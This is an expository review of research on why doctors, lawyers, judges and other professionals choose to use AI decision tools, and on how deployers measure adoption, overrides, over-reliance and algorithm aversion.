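# Why professionals choose to use AI tools in their decisions, and how deployers can support an informed and voluntary choice

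## What it means to adopt an AI tool, and how use is measured

AI tools for professional decisions are programs that assess a case, or draft a document about it, for a trained person who then decides. Software can mark suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist or score a defendant's chance of reoffending for a judge, and a language model (a program that generates text) can check a treatment plan for a clinician. The professional is still responsible for the result. The deployer is the organisation that makes the tool available and sets the terms of its use. The decision-subject is the person whose case it is, whether patient, client or defendant.

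In many workplaces, professionals can choose whether to use an AI tool. A figure for "AI adoption" can therefore count licences bought, people who have opened the program at least once, or decisions that changed because of the tool.

### Buying, consulting and following

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an interview study across four professions, separates an organisation's choice to procure and deploy a tool from its workers' choice to use it. For a doctor or a judge, adoption means using the tool voluntarily and consistently in their own work. Reliance is how far a professional's decision moves towards the AI's output after they consult it.

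Some professionals may never use an AI tool that their organization has bought. The Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group, offered 6,130 clinicians an AI scribe, which records the conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from the vendor, reports that 5,748 of them attended the training and 4,826 used the scribe at least once. About one in five of the clinicians offered the scribe therefore never used it.

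Professionals who consult an AI tool do not always follow its advice. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave its clinicians a language model that commented on a visit when they asked. They used it in about 60% of visits, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), but Penda's reviewers found many cases in which clinicians did not act on correct, usable feedback.

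Professionals also use AI tools that their organisation never bought. Pungitore and Mosier (2026), in *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians*, surveyed clinicians and medical students in Tucson, Arizona, and 43 of 44 respondents had used such tools for work in the previous six months. Only about 2.2% of those invited completed the survey, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, so the result shows that the practice exists but is weak evidence of how common it is.

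A professional can rely on an AI tool without having chosen to use it. If a tool puts its output on the screen unasked, a doctor may change a prescription in response to advice she never chose to seek. Yu and colleagues' claim that reliance presupposes adoption therefore holds only for tools that someone has to open.

### Voluntary and informed use

Use is voluntary when the professional can decline to consult the tool, and can reject its advice, without penalty. A caseworker who may choose not to use the tool, but whose manager marks her down each time she departs from its recommendation, is only partly free to choose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several conditions for genuine human oversight, including that going against the system should not harm a worker's career where the employer measures throughput.

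Use of a tool is informed when the user knows what the tool does, how often and on which cases it makes mistakes, and who is responsible for the result. An average error rate is not enough, because a tool that misreads 5% of all X-rays may misread far more of those taken from children, and a paediatrician needs to know the rate for children.

A professional's use of an AI tool can be informed or voluntary without being both. A lawyer may freely choose a research tool without knowing how often it invents cases, and a radiologist may know a system's error rates thoroughly but have no say in whether it runs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 distinction between the use of automation and its misuse (relying on it too much), disuse (relying on it too little) and abuse (imposing it without regard to the people affected).

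Arrangements differ in how much choice they leave to professionals. In the freest, professionals get AI support only when they ask for it. Penda's first version worked this way, with a button in the medical record. In the German breast-screening programme, radiologists at 12 sites chose for each examination whether to use ordinary software or a viewer with AI support (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Some deployers attach a condition. One American university health system let each physician decide whether to use an AI scribe but required an 11-minute training video before activation, according to *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*. Such a condition can make use better informed while leaving everyone free to refuse.

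Some organizations encourage use without requiring it. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* evaluates a pilot in which the medical group encouraged high use, and 45 of 79 clinicians reached the level it had set. The Cleveland Clinic gave department chairs dashboards on training and onboarding in their departments. Clinicians may feel slightly less free to choose if their chair follows the figures.

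Penda's second version, introduced in January 2025, is on by default and runs in the background of every visit. It shows a green tick when it detects no concern, a yellow bell that the clinician may ignore, and, for serious concerns, a red pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing. Clinicians still make the final decision but no longer choose whether to see a red alert, so the share of visits with AI feedback no longer measures how often they choose to use the tool.

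Use of an AI tool is mandated when a rule, a quota or a performance review requires it. The mandate may cover only looking at the tool's output, as when a law requires an official to see a score but leaves her free to decide differently. Measuring use starts to become a way of requiring it when the results reach whoever decides on pay and promotion. In *Adoption Telemetry*, a consultant's proposal for measuring AI use from software logs, Young (2026) therefore recommends measuring teams and never individuals. He argues that scoring each person would turn measurement into surveillance and damage the trust needed for honest usage data.

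### Counting consultations

The simplest measure of adoption is the share of cases in which a professional used the tool, out of those in which she could have. A doctor who could have used it in 250 cases and did so in 100 has a share of 40%.

Much of what organisations publish relies on looser measures. Young notes that Microsoft's dashboard for Copilot, its office assistant, counts anyone with at least one intentional action in the past 28 days as an active user. A colleague who tried the assistant once this month would count the same as the doctor with her 100 consultations. The Cleveland Clinic reports that clinicians used the scribe in 70% of eligible encounters after a year. This is a far more demanding measure, but it covers only clinicians who had used the scribe at least 50 times, so it leaves out those who tried it and gave up early.

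Counting people and counting cases can give very different measures of use. In the first eight months of an AI scribe's rollout in Stanford's emergency department, where each physician decided patient by patient whether to use it, 38% of attending physicians used the scribe, but physicians used it in only 11.2% of encounters (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*). The measure also depends on whether one counts examinations or individual readings. Two radiologists read each German mammogram. At least one of them used the AI viewer in 260,739 of 461,818 examinations (56%), and both did in 107,769 (23%). Counted by individual readings, the share is 40%.

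None of these figures shows why someone did not use the tool. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a pilot among nurse practitioners and similar staff in which individual use ranged from 30% to 89% of encounters. Neither the hospital nor the vendor recorded why staff did not use the scribe. Such data cannot distinguish a clinician who judged the scribe unsuitable for a visit from one who forgot about it.

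### Following and overriding

Suppose the doctor's tool answers yes-or-no questions, and later evidence shows which answers were right. The tool is wrong in 20 of her 100 consultations, and she follows it in 12 of those. It is right in the other 80, and she rejects its answer in 16 of those.

| Measure | What it divides | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases consulted | Consultations by eligible cases | 100 / 250 | 40% |
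| Acceptance rate | Recommendations followed by all received | (12 + 64) / 100 | 76% |
| Override rate | Recommendations rejected by all received | (8 + 16) / 100 | 24% |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong recommendations followed by all wrong ones | 12 / 20 | 60% |
| Under-reliance rate | Right recommendations rejected by all right ones | 16 / 80 | 20% |

The override rate is the easiest measure for deployers to obtain, since software can log every acceptance and rejection, but it is close to useless as evidence of good use. A colleague might receive the same 100 recommendations and reject all 20 wrong ones and 4 right ones. His override rate is 24%, the same as the first doctor's, but he decides 96 cases correctly and she decides 72. His over-reliance rate is zero and his under-reliance rate is 5%. A third doctor who accepts everything catches none of the tool's errors and gets 80 cases right,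 the same as the tool alone.

A high override rate is also hard to interpret. In the German programme, the viewer shows an alert when a radiologist has judged an examination normal but the software rates it as highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 52%. It is hard to establish whether they were right, because women whom neither reader flagged had no further tests. Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance requires knowing the right answer, which a deployer can learn only by waiting for outcomes or paying independent experts to review cases. The review has to include agreements as well as overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

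The two error rates also have to appear together, because a person can bring over-reliance to zero by rejecting all advice, or under-reliance to zero by accepting all of it. A score that combines the two rates can mislead as well. When most advice is right, the score can rise merely because people accept more of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding written explanations to AI advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants became no better at catching errors. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

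Over-reliance and under-reliance are outcomes, while automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that can produce them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even against contrary evidence, which can lead to over-reliance. People show algorithm aversion when they avoid an algorithm even though it outperforms people, especially after seeing it err. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) recounts the forecasting experiment behind the term, by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake lost more trust than people who saw a human make the same one. An error rate alone is not enough to show either tendency. For example, the doctor who followed 12 wrong recommendations may have checked each one but lacked the knowledge to see the fault.

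### Why the first judgement has to be on record

She may also have held the same wrong opinion before she opened the tool. Suppose she had written down her own view each time. Of the 12 wrong recommendations she followed, 7 matched her view and 5 replaced a correct one. Of the 64 right recommendations she followed, 48 matched her view and 16 corrected it. The tool therefore raised her accuracy from 61 cases in 100 to 72. The acceptance rate of 76% doesn't show this improvement, because it could be the same if the tool had never changed her mind.

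*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures reliance only when a person's first view differs from the AI's advice, because agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the tool. The person may keep a correct view or abandon it for wrong advice, and may keep a wrong view or give it up for right advice. The doctor started with the correct answer in only 13 of the 20 cases where the tool was wrong, and she abandoned it in 5, so her over-reliance on this stricter measure is 5 out of 13, or 38%.

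Researchers use both versions. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used the broader definition of over-reliance and ten looked at changes from a first decision, so two published rates with similar names may not be comparable. Participants in 20 of the 22 were novices at the task, so the numbers may not apply to professionals.

Some workflows produce a first judgement made without the AI, with no extra effort. The German alert appears only after the radiologist has read the images and found nothing. But the same viewer also tags some examinations as "normal" in the worklist before anyone reads them, so those have no such judgement. Penda's auditors made a similar comparison possible by checking the patient record from before the AI's feedback against the final version.

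*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how researchers can use a control group to estimate acceptance without such a record. If 40 of 100 people working without AI disagree with its recommendation on a case, but only 30 of 100 disagree after seeing it, an estimated 10 of a possible 40 have changed their answer to match the recommendation. The acceptance rate is therefore 25%. This estimate describes groups, so a deployer cannot use it to learn how any particular doctor uses the advice.

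### Estimates and drafts

Many professional judgements are numbers, such as a risk or a sum of damages, and people can move part of the way towards advice. Psychologists measure the movement as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

A doctor estimates a patient's risk of a complication at 40%, the tool estimates 60%, and she settles on 55%. The weight she gave the tool's advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it entirely. The weight is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate.

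People usually give their own opinion more weight than anyone else's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. A weight of 0.3 for an AI's estimate therefore doesn't prove algorithm aversion; a researcher would need to show that people give the same advice more weight when it comes from a person. An average can also hide how people behave. As Love and colleagues point out, someone who ignores advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% averages 0.3 without ever compromising. Nor does the weight measure accuracy. If the complication occurs in 45% of comparable patients, the doctor's move from 40% to 55%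 doubled her error from 5 to 10 percentage points.

These measures suit drafted text poorly because a letter or note seldom has one right version. In the hospital study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases. When they kept more than a tenth of the draft, about 86% of its text went into the message they sent. That percentage measures how much wording they kept, but not how carefully they checked it.

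## How professionals decide whether a tool is worth consulting

Researchers have mostly studied why professionals consult AI tools by asking them, through questionnaires, interviews and hypothetical cases. The answers suggest that professionals judge a tool task by task. For example, a doctor may use AI every day to summarise research but never to help with a diagnosis.

### Current use in medicine and law

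The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) received replies from 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% named at least one way they used AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and slightly less than double the 38% in 2023. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives 81%, but that figure includes another 9% who were unsure what AI their practice offered.

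Physicians use AI mostly for reading and paperwork. In the survey, 39% used it to summarise medical research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis.

Surveys of lawyers also report high AI use, though they measure it differently. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases its headline figure on a survey of more than 700 lawyers about AI at work. According to Law360's *The 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 70% of attorneys at law firms use AI at least once a week. 8am (2026), which sells software to law firms, found that 69% of 1,300 legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier, but only 46% of firms had introduced such tools. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that 8am's survey ran in September and October 2025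 and that most firms still had no formal AI policy or training programme.

Judges use AI less often. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. Of these, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. With so few replies, the first figure has a sampling error of about nine percentage points either way, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply.

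### What the acceptance models explain

Since the 1980s, researchers have explained choices like these with models of technology acceptance. In the best known, the Technology Acceptance Model, two beliefs shape a person's intention to use a system, and that intention leads to use. Perceived usefulness is how much she thinks the system would improve her work, and perceived ease of use is how little effort she expects it to take.

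In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) found that people's use of a system correlated with how useful and how easy to use they believed it was, and that the correlation was stronger for usefulness. His analysis also suggested that ease of use increases use by making a system seem more useful, since it takes less effort. A doctor may put up with a clumsy program if it catches drug interactions she would miss, but she has little reason to open an easy-to-use one that gives her only information she already has.

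*User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) compared eight models and merged them into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT. Two of its four determinants, performance expectancy and effort expectancy, are close to usefulness and ease of use. Social influence is the user's sense that people who matter to her think she should use the system. Facilitating conditions are the equipment, training and technical help that make use possible. How much each determinant matters can vary with the user's age, gender and experience, and with whether use is voluntary.

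Venkatesh and colleagues tested the models by following 215 employees at four organisations that were introducing new software. Employees could choose whether to use it at two of them, one of which offered a program for online meetings and the other a database of industry standards. Analysts at a bank had to use a new program to evaluate accounts, and accountants at a public agency had to use a new bookkeeping system. Employees answered questionnaires after training and again one and three months after the software came in. System logs recorded how long they used it over six months.

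In the version of the Technology Acceptance Model that includes social influence, it predicted intention to use a tool only where use was compulsory, and only early on. Just after training, its weight was 0.20 in compulsory settings and 0.02 in voluntary ones (zero means no effect). By three months it had no significant effect in either setting. The weight of usefulness was between 0.42 and 0.61 throughout. These results suggest that when professionals are free to decline a tool, their department head's enthusiasm matters far less than whether the tool helps them.

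Physicians' own accounts support this. In the American Medical Association survey, 88% said validation of a tool's safety and efficacy by a trusted body was important for adoption, and 86% wanted assurances about data privacy. Only 48% said the same of a recommendation from leaders in their practice or specialty, and 44% of use by physicians they know. But people may not notice how much their colleagues influence them. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier study of a deployed hospital system as evidence that a doctor may not use a model unless her peers endorse it.

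UTAUT explained about 70% of the variation in employees' intentions to use a system, but intention doesn't always lead to use. Most studies that apply these models ask people what they plan to do, or how much they think they use a system. An early exception, *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, measured actual use of an email system. Enthusiasm can also be much more common than use. In the American Medical Association survey, 57% to 58% of physicians were enthusiastic about AI for documentation tasks, but only 28% had used it for them. Some of the others may not have had such a tool.

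Attitudes toward AI and use of it can move in opposite directions. Weekly use among law-firm attorneys rose sharply between 2025 and 2026, but according to Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), the share who felt positive about AI fell from 38% to 16% among those who used it up to twice a week. Some enthusiasts may have become heavier users and left that group. Others may use AI without liking it, because it saves time or because their firm expects it. Nearly three-quarters of the law-firm users said it made their work easier.

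The models also explain little about why a professional finds a tool useful. Researchers developed them by studying word processors, email and accounting systems, which don't give advice about patients. A doctor considering an AI's advice has to ask whether it is right for this patient and who will be harmed if it is wrong.

### Four factors from sixteen interviews

Between October 2023 and October 2024, Yu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University held 16 video interviews of 45 to 60 minutes. Six participants came from medicine, four from journalism, four from public health and welfare, and two from law. Five of the 16 were mainly researchers who had worked closely with practitioners. The team asked each participant how AI was used in their field and what led people to use it or refuse it, then sorted the answers into four factors.

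Experience and personal taste both affect how professionals use AI. Participants said that experienced practitioners know things about a case that no model has been given, so they treat an AI recommendation as one more piece of information. One public-sector participant used AI for brainstorming but believed in "authoring everything I write myself".

Professionals have beliefs about a model's faults and abilities, and they can be wrong about both. Many participants worried about invented facts and advice given without reasons. A participant from law said that defence lawyers could cross-examine the probation officers who used to assess risk in court, but cannot cross-examine a risk score. A participant from medicine noted that doctors are used to asking colleagues for second opinions and questioning the answers, whereas many AI tools give only one recommendation. Participants were more positive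 about chatbots, which they could question. Exposure also helped. One participant had seen clinicians become more interested after their hospital launched a secure language model for all of them.

Participants named lawsuits, damage to reputation, uncertainty about who would be liable, and extra work as consequences for the professional. In professions where burnout is common, even a little extra effort can put people off. The last factor is how the professional expects AI use to affect others. For example, a news company may want more articles while its journalists want better ones, and a doctor may fear that a biased tool will harm her most vulnerable patients.

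The acceptance models can account for workload and perceived benefit, but not for liability or harm to a client. Yu and colleagues turned the factors into a list of questions, which they call an AI adoption sheet, for developers, researchers and policymakers to answer before introducing a tool.

| Factor | Questions on the sheet |
|---|---|
| Background | How does professional experience shape the person's choice? Could personal biases affect it? |
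| Perception of the model | What flaws does the person see in it? Does she doubt its abilities or trustworthiness? What does she think it can do, and what would she gain? |
| Consequences for the professional | What legal, professional or political liability might she face? Is she unsure about the consequences? How would her workload change? |
| Implications for others | How does she think AI use affects her organisation? How does she think it affects decision-subjects? |

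### Why lawyers searched documents with AI and doctors seldom did

Participants mentioned 34 distinct uses of AI, and Yu and colleagues chose two to compare across professions. One was finding and analysing relevant material in large sets of documents or data, which lawyers call e-discovery. Nine participants from journalism, law and the public sector described it. Doctors have a similar task when they review a patient's history. AI could save them much of the work, but the medical participants said clinicians seldom used it.

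Journalists had the most to gain from AI search because they often report on subjects outside their expertise, and a mistake at the research stage might bring only a mild reprimand. All four journalists described it as extremely helpful.

Lawyers had more reason to hesitate. A tool may fail to find a document that a person would recognise as important, and an associate who has read the whole file is valuable to the firm. Lawyers also risk breaching confidentiality if they put a client's information into a chatbot. Yet the tools made research faster, so firms could take on more cases and clients who pay by the hour could pay less.

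Doctors saw similar risks and less benefit. They trusted their own judgement, already had validated methods such as standard risk scores, and were unsure what AI would add. One pointed out that clinicians carry malpractice insurance and asked whether algorithms should too. A hospital might also want to use the time AI saves to have each doctor see more patients, which may not be good for the patients.

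Expertise and legal risk alone therefore cannot explain the difference, because lawyers and doctors have plenty of both. The difference seems to depend more on the expected benefit, and on whether the client or patient shares in it. But Yu and colleagues already knew which professions used the tools when they judged how each factor applied. With four broad factors to draw on, they could probably have explained the opposite result too.

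Doctors' behaviour has also changed since the interviews. In the American Medical Association surveys, the share of physicians who used AI to summarise charts rose from 12% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. Summarising a chart meets much the same need as searching it, though the two tasks are not quite the same. The finding that doctors seldom use AI for this work therefore describes 2023 and 2024 better than the present.

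### Why doctors adapted messages with AI and lawyers did not

The other comparison was about adapting a message to its audience, for example by translating it, removing jargon or changing its tone. Four participants from journalism, medicine and the public sector mentioned it, but neither of the two from law did.

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to what each profession values in its own use of language. One legal participant called lawyers "the world's most highly paid rhetoricians", and a lawyer who lets AI choose the wording may feel that she is giving up the skill her client pays for. A doctor's skill lies elsewhere. Medical participants welcomed AI for simplifying text, since plain explanations help patients take part in decisions about treatment, though one insisted that it could not replace the conversation in which doctor and patient decide together. In public health, where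 staff are few and overworked, saving time was a sufficient reason to use AI.

Participants across the professions were concerned about quality. One public-health participant asked a model for analogies to explain vaccines to different communities. It suggested a football match for Latino and Hispanic readers and a bulletproof vest for Black readers. When the participant repeated the experiment later, the model no longer did this. A professional who stopped after the first answer would have kept an outdated opinion of the tool.

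The evidence about lawyers is thin. It consists of two people not mentioning this use, although Yu and colleagues note that a 2024 survey of the legal profession did not list it either. According to the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026), many firms do have lawyers or staff who use AI to draft a first version or condense a long email chain, but lawyers may still want to choose the final words to a client themselves. Among physicians, the share using AI to draft replies to patients rose from 9% in 2024 to 19% in 2026, and the share using it for translation rose from 14% to 18%.

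Sixteen interviews can reveal professionals' reasons, but not how common those reasons are. All the participants worked in the United States, and the researchers found them through collaborators, published articles and other participants' recommendations. Participants had to have experience with AI in their field, so the study excluded people who had never tried it, who may have had the strongest reasons to refuse. No one has shown that the adoption sheet predicts whether professionals will use a tool. The sheet lists what to ask, but doesn't explain how to weigh a large saving of time against a small risk of a lawsuit.

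### Trust, values and experience

Later research supports parts of this account. In *An exploratory study of factors influencing the use of Generative AI*, Heavin, Phillips-Wren and Jefferson (2026) surveyed 215 people in the United States and Ireland about ChatGPT and similar tools. They conclude that trust and usefulness are not enough to explain use of the tools, and that personal values are a "missing link".

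By their own figures, values explained little of the variation in answers. Trust alone accounted for about 37% of it, usefulness added 7.5 percentage points, and values added only 1.7. The order matters because the three overlap, and the calculation credits any shared variation to whichever is entered first. More than half of the variation remained unexplained even with values included, so trust and usefulness were indeed not enough.

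The survey is also weaker evidence about professionals than its description suggests. It included students, and 60% of respondents were aged 18 to 24. It examined why people agree with one statement, that it is "a good idea" to use such a tool to support one's decisions, rather than why they use one. A lawyer could agree with that statement and never consult AI about a case. The result fits the Carnegie Mellon interviews on one limited point, that some people object to AI on principle, however well it works.

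Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, ran an experiment with 420 US family doctors and internists between May 2023 and January 2024. The physicians read about a patient and a fictional AI tool called MedAssist. Some were randomly assigned to decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and others whether to refer the patient for an ADHD assessment. Some received more information about the tool than others. Neither the type of decision nor the amount of information changed how confident the physicians were in their decision or how much they thought the tool had improved care.

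Experience with AI made more difference. Physicians who had used AI before, or knew it well, agreed more strongly that the tool had made them more confident and improved their care. But they did not trust it more, and were no more willing to use it in their own practice. Since the researchers could not assign experience at random, physicians who already expected AI to help them may have sought it out.

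### The same clinician, different choices

*Recalibrating AI in clinical decision-making* (2026), based on interviews with 29 clinicians in various roles, found that they had no settled answer to whether they accepted AI. They moved between five ways of dealing with it (withdrawn, concealed, selective, cautious and routine) depending on the risk, their responsibility and the clinical situation. As they did, they changed how much AI shaped a judgement and how openly they used it. A questionnaire given only once can miss these changes.

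On this view, a clinician might use AI routinely for notes, cautiously for a drug dose and not at all for a patient whose condition puzzles her. Researchers who define adoption as consistent use might count her as a partial adopter, even though she follows a consistent rule about which cases suit the tool. Because some clinicians conceal their use of AI, a survey or an interview with a manager present could also miss some of it.

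### Workflow, stakes and ease of checking

Professionals may decide whether to consult a tool by how well it fits their existing work, before they have thought about its accuracy. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly in intensive and emergency care, at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in early 2025. Of six features of an AI tool, the clinicians rated not disrupting their workflow highest, with 91% calling it important. One nurse said people would avoid a tool that made them click more. When 11 clinicians compared mock alerts, ten preferred a version that let them opt in to the recommendation, though other differences between the versions may have contributed to this preference.

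Judges show a similar preference for tools close to their usual work. Jaitley and colleagues found that judges used legal AI tools, such as those built into the Westlaw research service, more than general chatbots like ChatGPT. A judge who already has Westlaw open needs no new program and may also trust its publisher more, but the survey doesn't show how much each reason matters.

Higher stakes make professionals more careful. At Emory, 75% of clinicians said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, but only 47% for one who was getting worse and 44% for one who was critically ill. Kim and colleagues found that physicians deciding on a prescription, the higher-stakes decision, trusted the tool slightly less than those deciding on a referral and relied more on their own examination. The comparisons in that study were exploratory, so some differences may look significant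 by chance.

But high stakes do not always make AI less welcome. Five of the Emory clinicians discussed a hypothetical case of septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were sceptical of AI for the first fluids and antibiotics, which already had a protocol, and more receptive for harder choices later, such as whether to give steroids. Bad advice can do more harm in a serious decision, but good advice can also help more if the clinician is unsure what to do. Five people discussing a hypothetical patient cannot establish how often the potential benefit outweighs the potential harm. All the Emory results also rely on what clinicians said about hypothetical cases and mock alerts, and the study team included researchers on a trial of the real alert.

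Much of the rest of the decision to consult a tool may depend on whether the professional can check its output. One public-sector participant in the Carnegie Mellon study used AI to write spreadsheet formulas. A wrong formula failed when the participant typed it in, so finding the error took almost no effort, and the tool could be worth consulting even if it was wrong fairly often.

A summary of a patient's record is harder to check. Suppose it saves a doctor ten minutes of reading, and comparing all its statements with the record takes her three minutes. She gains seven minutes. But to find out whether the summary has left out an allergy, she has to read the whole record, which takes up all the time she saved. Skipping that check may be reasonable when she is preparing for a routine visit but reckless when she is about to prescribe.

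Lawyers face the same problem with document search. An attorney can quickly tell whether the documents a tool finds are relevant, but she can't tell what it missed without searching the rest. The tool may still be worth using if the case has more documents than her team could read, because any other search would miss some too. If the case has only 50 documents, she might as well read them all.

The user's skills matter as well. A caseworker who speaks Spanish can correct an AI translation of a letter to a Spanish-speaking family in a minute or two. If the next family speaks Vietnamese and she does not, the same tool gives her a letter she cannot check. She might send it if it only confirms the time of an appointment, but find an interpreter if it tells the family they are about to lose their benefits.

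## How errors and the power to adjust the output affect use

A professional who checks an AI tool's output will eventually find a mistake. Whether she keeps using the tool depends partly on how harshly she judges the mistake.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the five experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name. In one, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read real applicants' test scores, essay ratings, work experience and other details, then predicted how well each had done compared with classmates, as a percentile. The researchers had built a statistical model to predict the same percentiles from the same information.

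Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. The first group made 15 practice forecasts and, after each, saw their own forecast, the model's forecast and the true result. The second saw only their own forecasts and the results, the third saw only the model's forecasts and the results, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten applicants, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

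In the practice round, the model's forecasts missed by 23 percentiles on average, and those of the people forecasting alongside it missed by 27. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Average confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, was 3.04 among those with no practice and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves or their willingness to bet on their own forecasts.

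In two of the other experiments, people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers and made almost twice as much error as the model. In another, participants could bet on a stranger's forecasts instead of their own. In all three experiments, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 people across the five experiments who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

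The effect was larger in the admissions experiment than in the two airline experiments. The published test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both sets of forecasts and betting against the model in the admissions experiment, compared with 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline experiments. In the larger airline experiment, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Within this group, 63% of those who had not watched the model forecast bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. A tool with a large and obvious advantage may therefore lose fewer users after an error, but the airline participants were also older and took part online, which could also explain the smaller effect.

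Unrealistic expectations may explain part of the reaction. People with no practice expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only six. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025) describes a "perfect automation schema", a belief that machines should not err, which leads people to take one error as a sign that the whole system is faulty. But participants also overrated themselves, expecting to get 17 states exactly right when people managed about two.

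Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* reports later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti that suggests another reason. When an outcome is very uncertain, people may prefer a human forecaster whose accuracy varies widely, because they are willing to risk a very bad forecast for a better chance of a very good one.

### When people prefer the algorithm

People often favour algorithms before they have seen them make errors. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, all received the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the true weight) and could then revise their guess. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. People moved 45% of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 30% of the way towards the human advice.

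The same thing happened when people forecast songs' chart positions (37% versus 21%) and one stranger's attraction to another (38% versus 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. Participants in *Algorithm appreciation* got no feedback on how accurate the algorithm was. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not yet seen the model perform either preferred it or were about evenly split.

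Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on what they would use instead. In a version of the airline task without feedback, Logg and colleagues found that 88% of people would rather have their pay depend on the algorithm's estimate than on another participant's, but only 66% preferred the algorithm's estimate to their own. A doctor or caseworker with an AI tool usually compares it with her own judgement, so the 66% figure is closer to her situation.

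Logg and colleagues also compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals, most of whom were US government employees or contractors. Both groups guessed the weight of the person in the photograph and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. Members of the public gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, which suggests that they were more attached to their own judgement than averse to algorithms.

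This made the professionals' forecasts somewhat less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well with human advice, but the public did better with algorithmic advice because they used it more. The comparison rests on only three events, and for one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to something that then happened. The groups also differed in gender as well as expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the public. Still, Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which experienced attorneys gave less weight than law students to advice about likely verdicts.

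### What the meta-analyses add

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Jackson Lu of MIT and seven colleagues, examines why some studies find that people are averse to AI and others find that they appreciate it. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), it covers 163 studies, more than 82,000 reactions and 93 kinds of decision. Lu and his colleagues argue that people prefer AI only when they think that it is more capable than a person and that the decision does not need to take account of individual circumstances. For example, people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud, but not for therapy, job interviews or medical diagnosis.

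One version of the analysis splits the decisions at the median on both ratings. The figures below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means people preferred AI.

| Perceived capability of AI | Need to treat the person as an individual | Average preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | +0.20 |
| High | High | −0.36 |
| Low | High | −0.40 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 |

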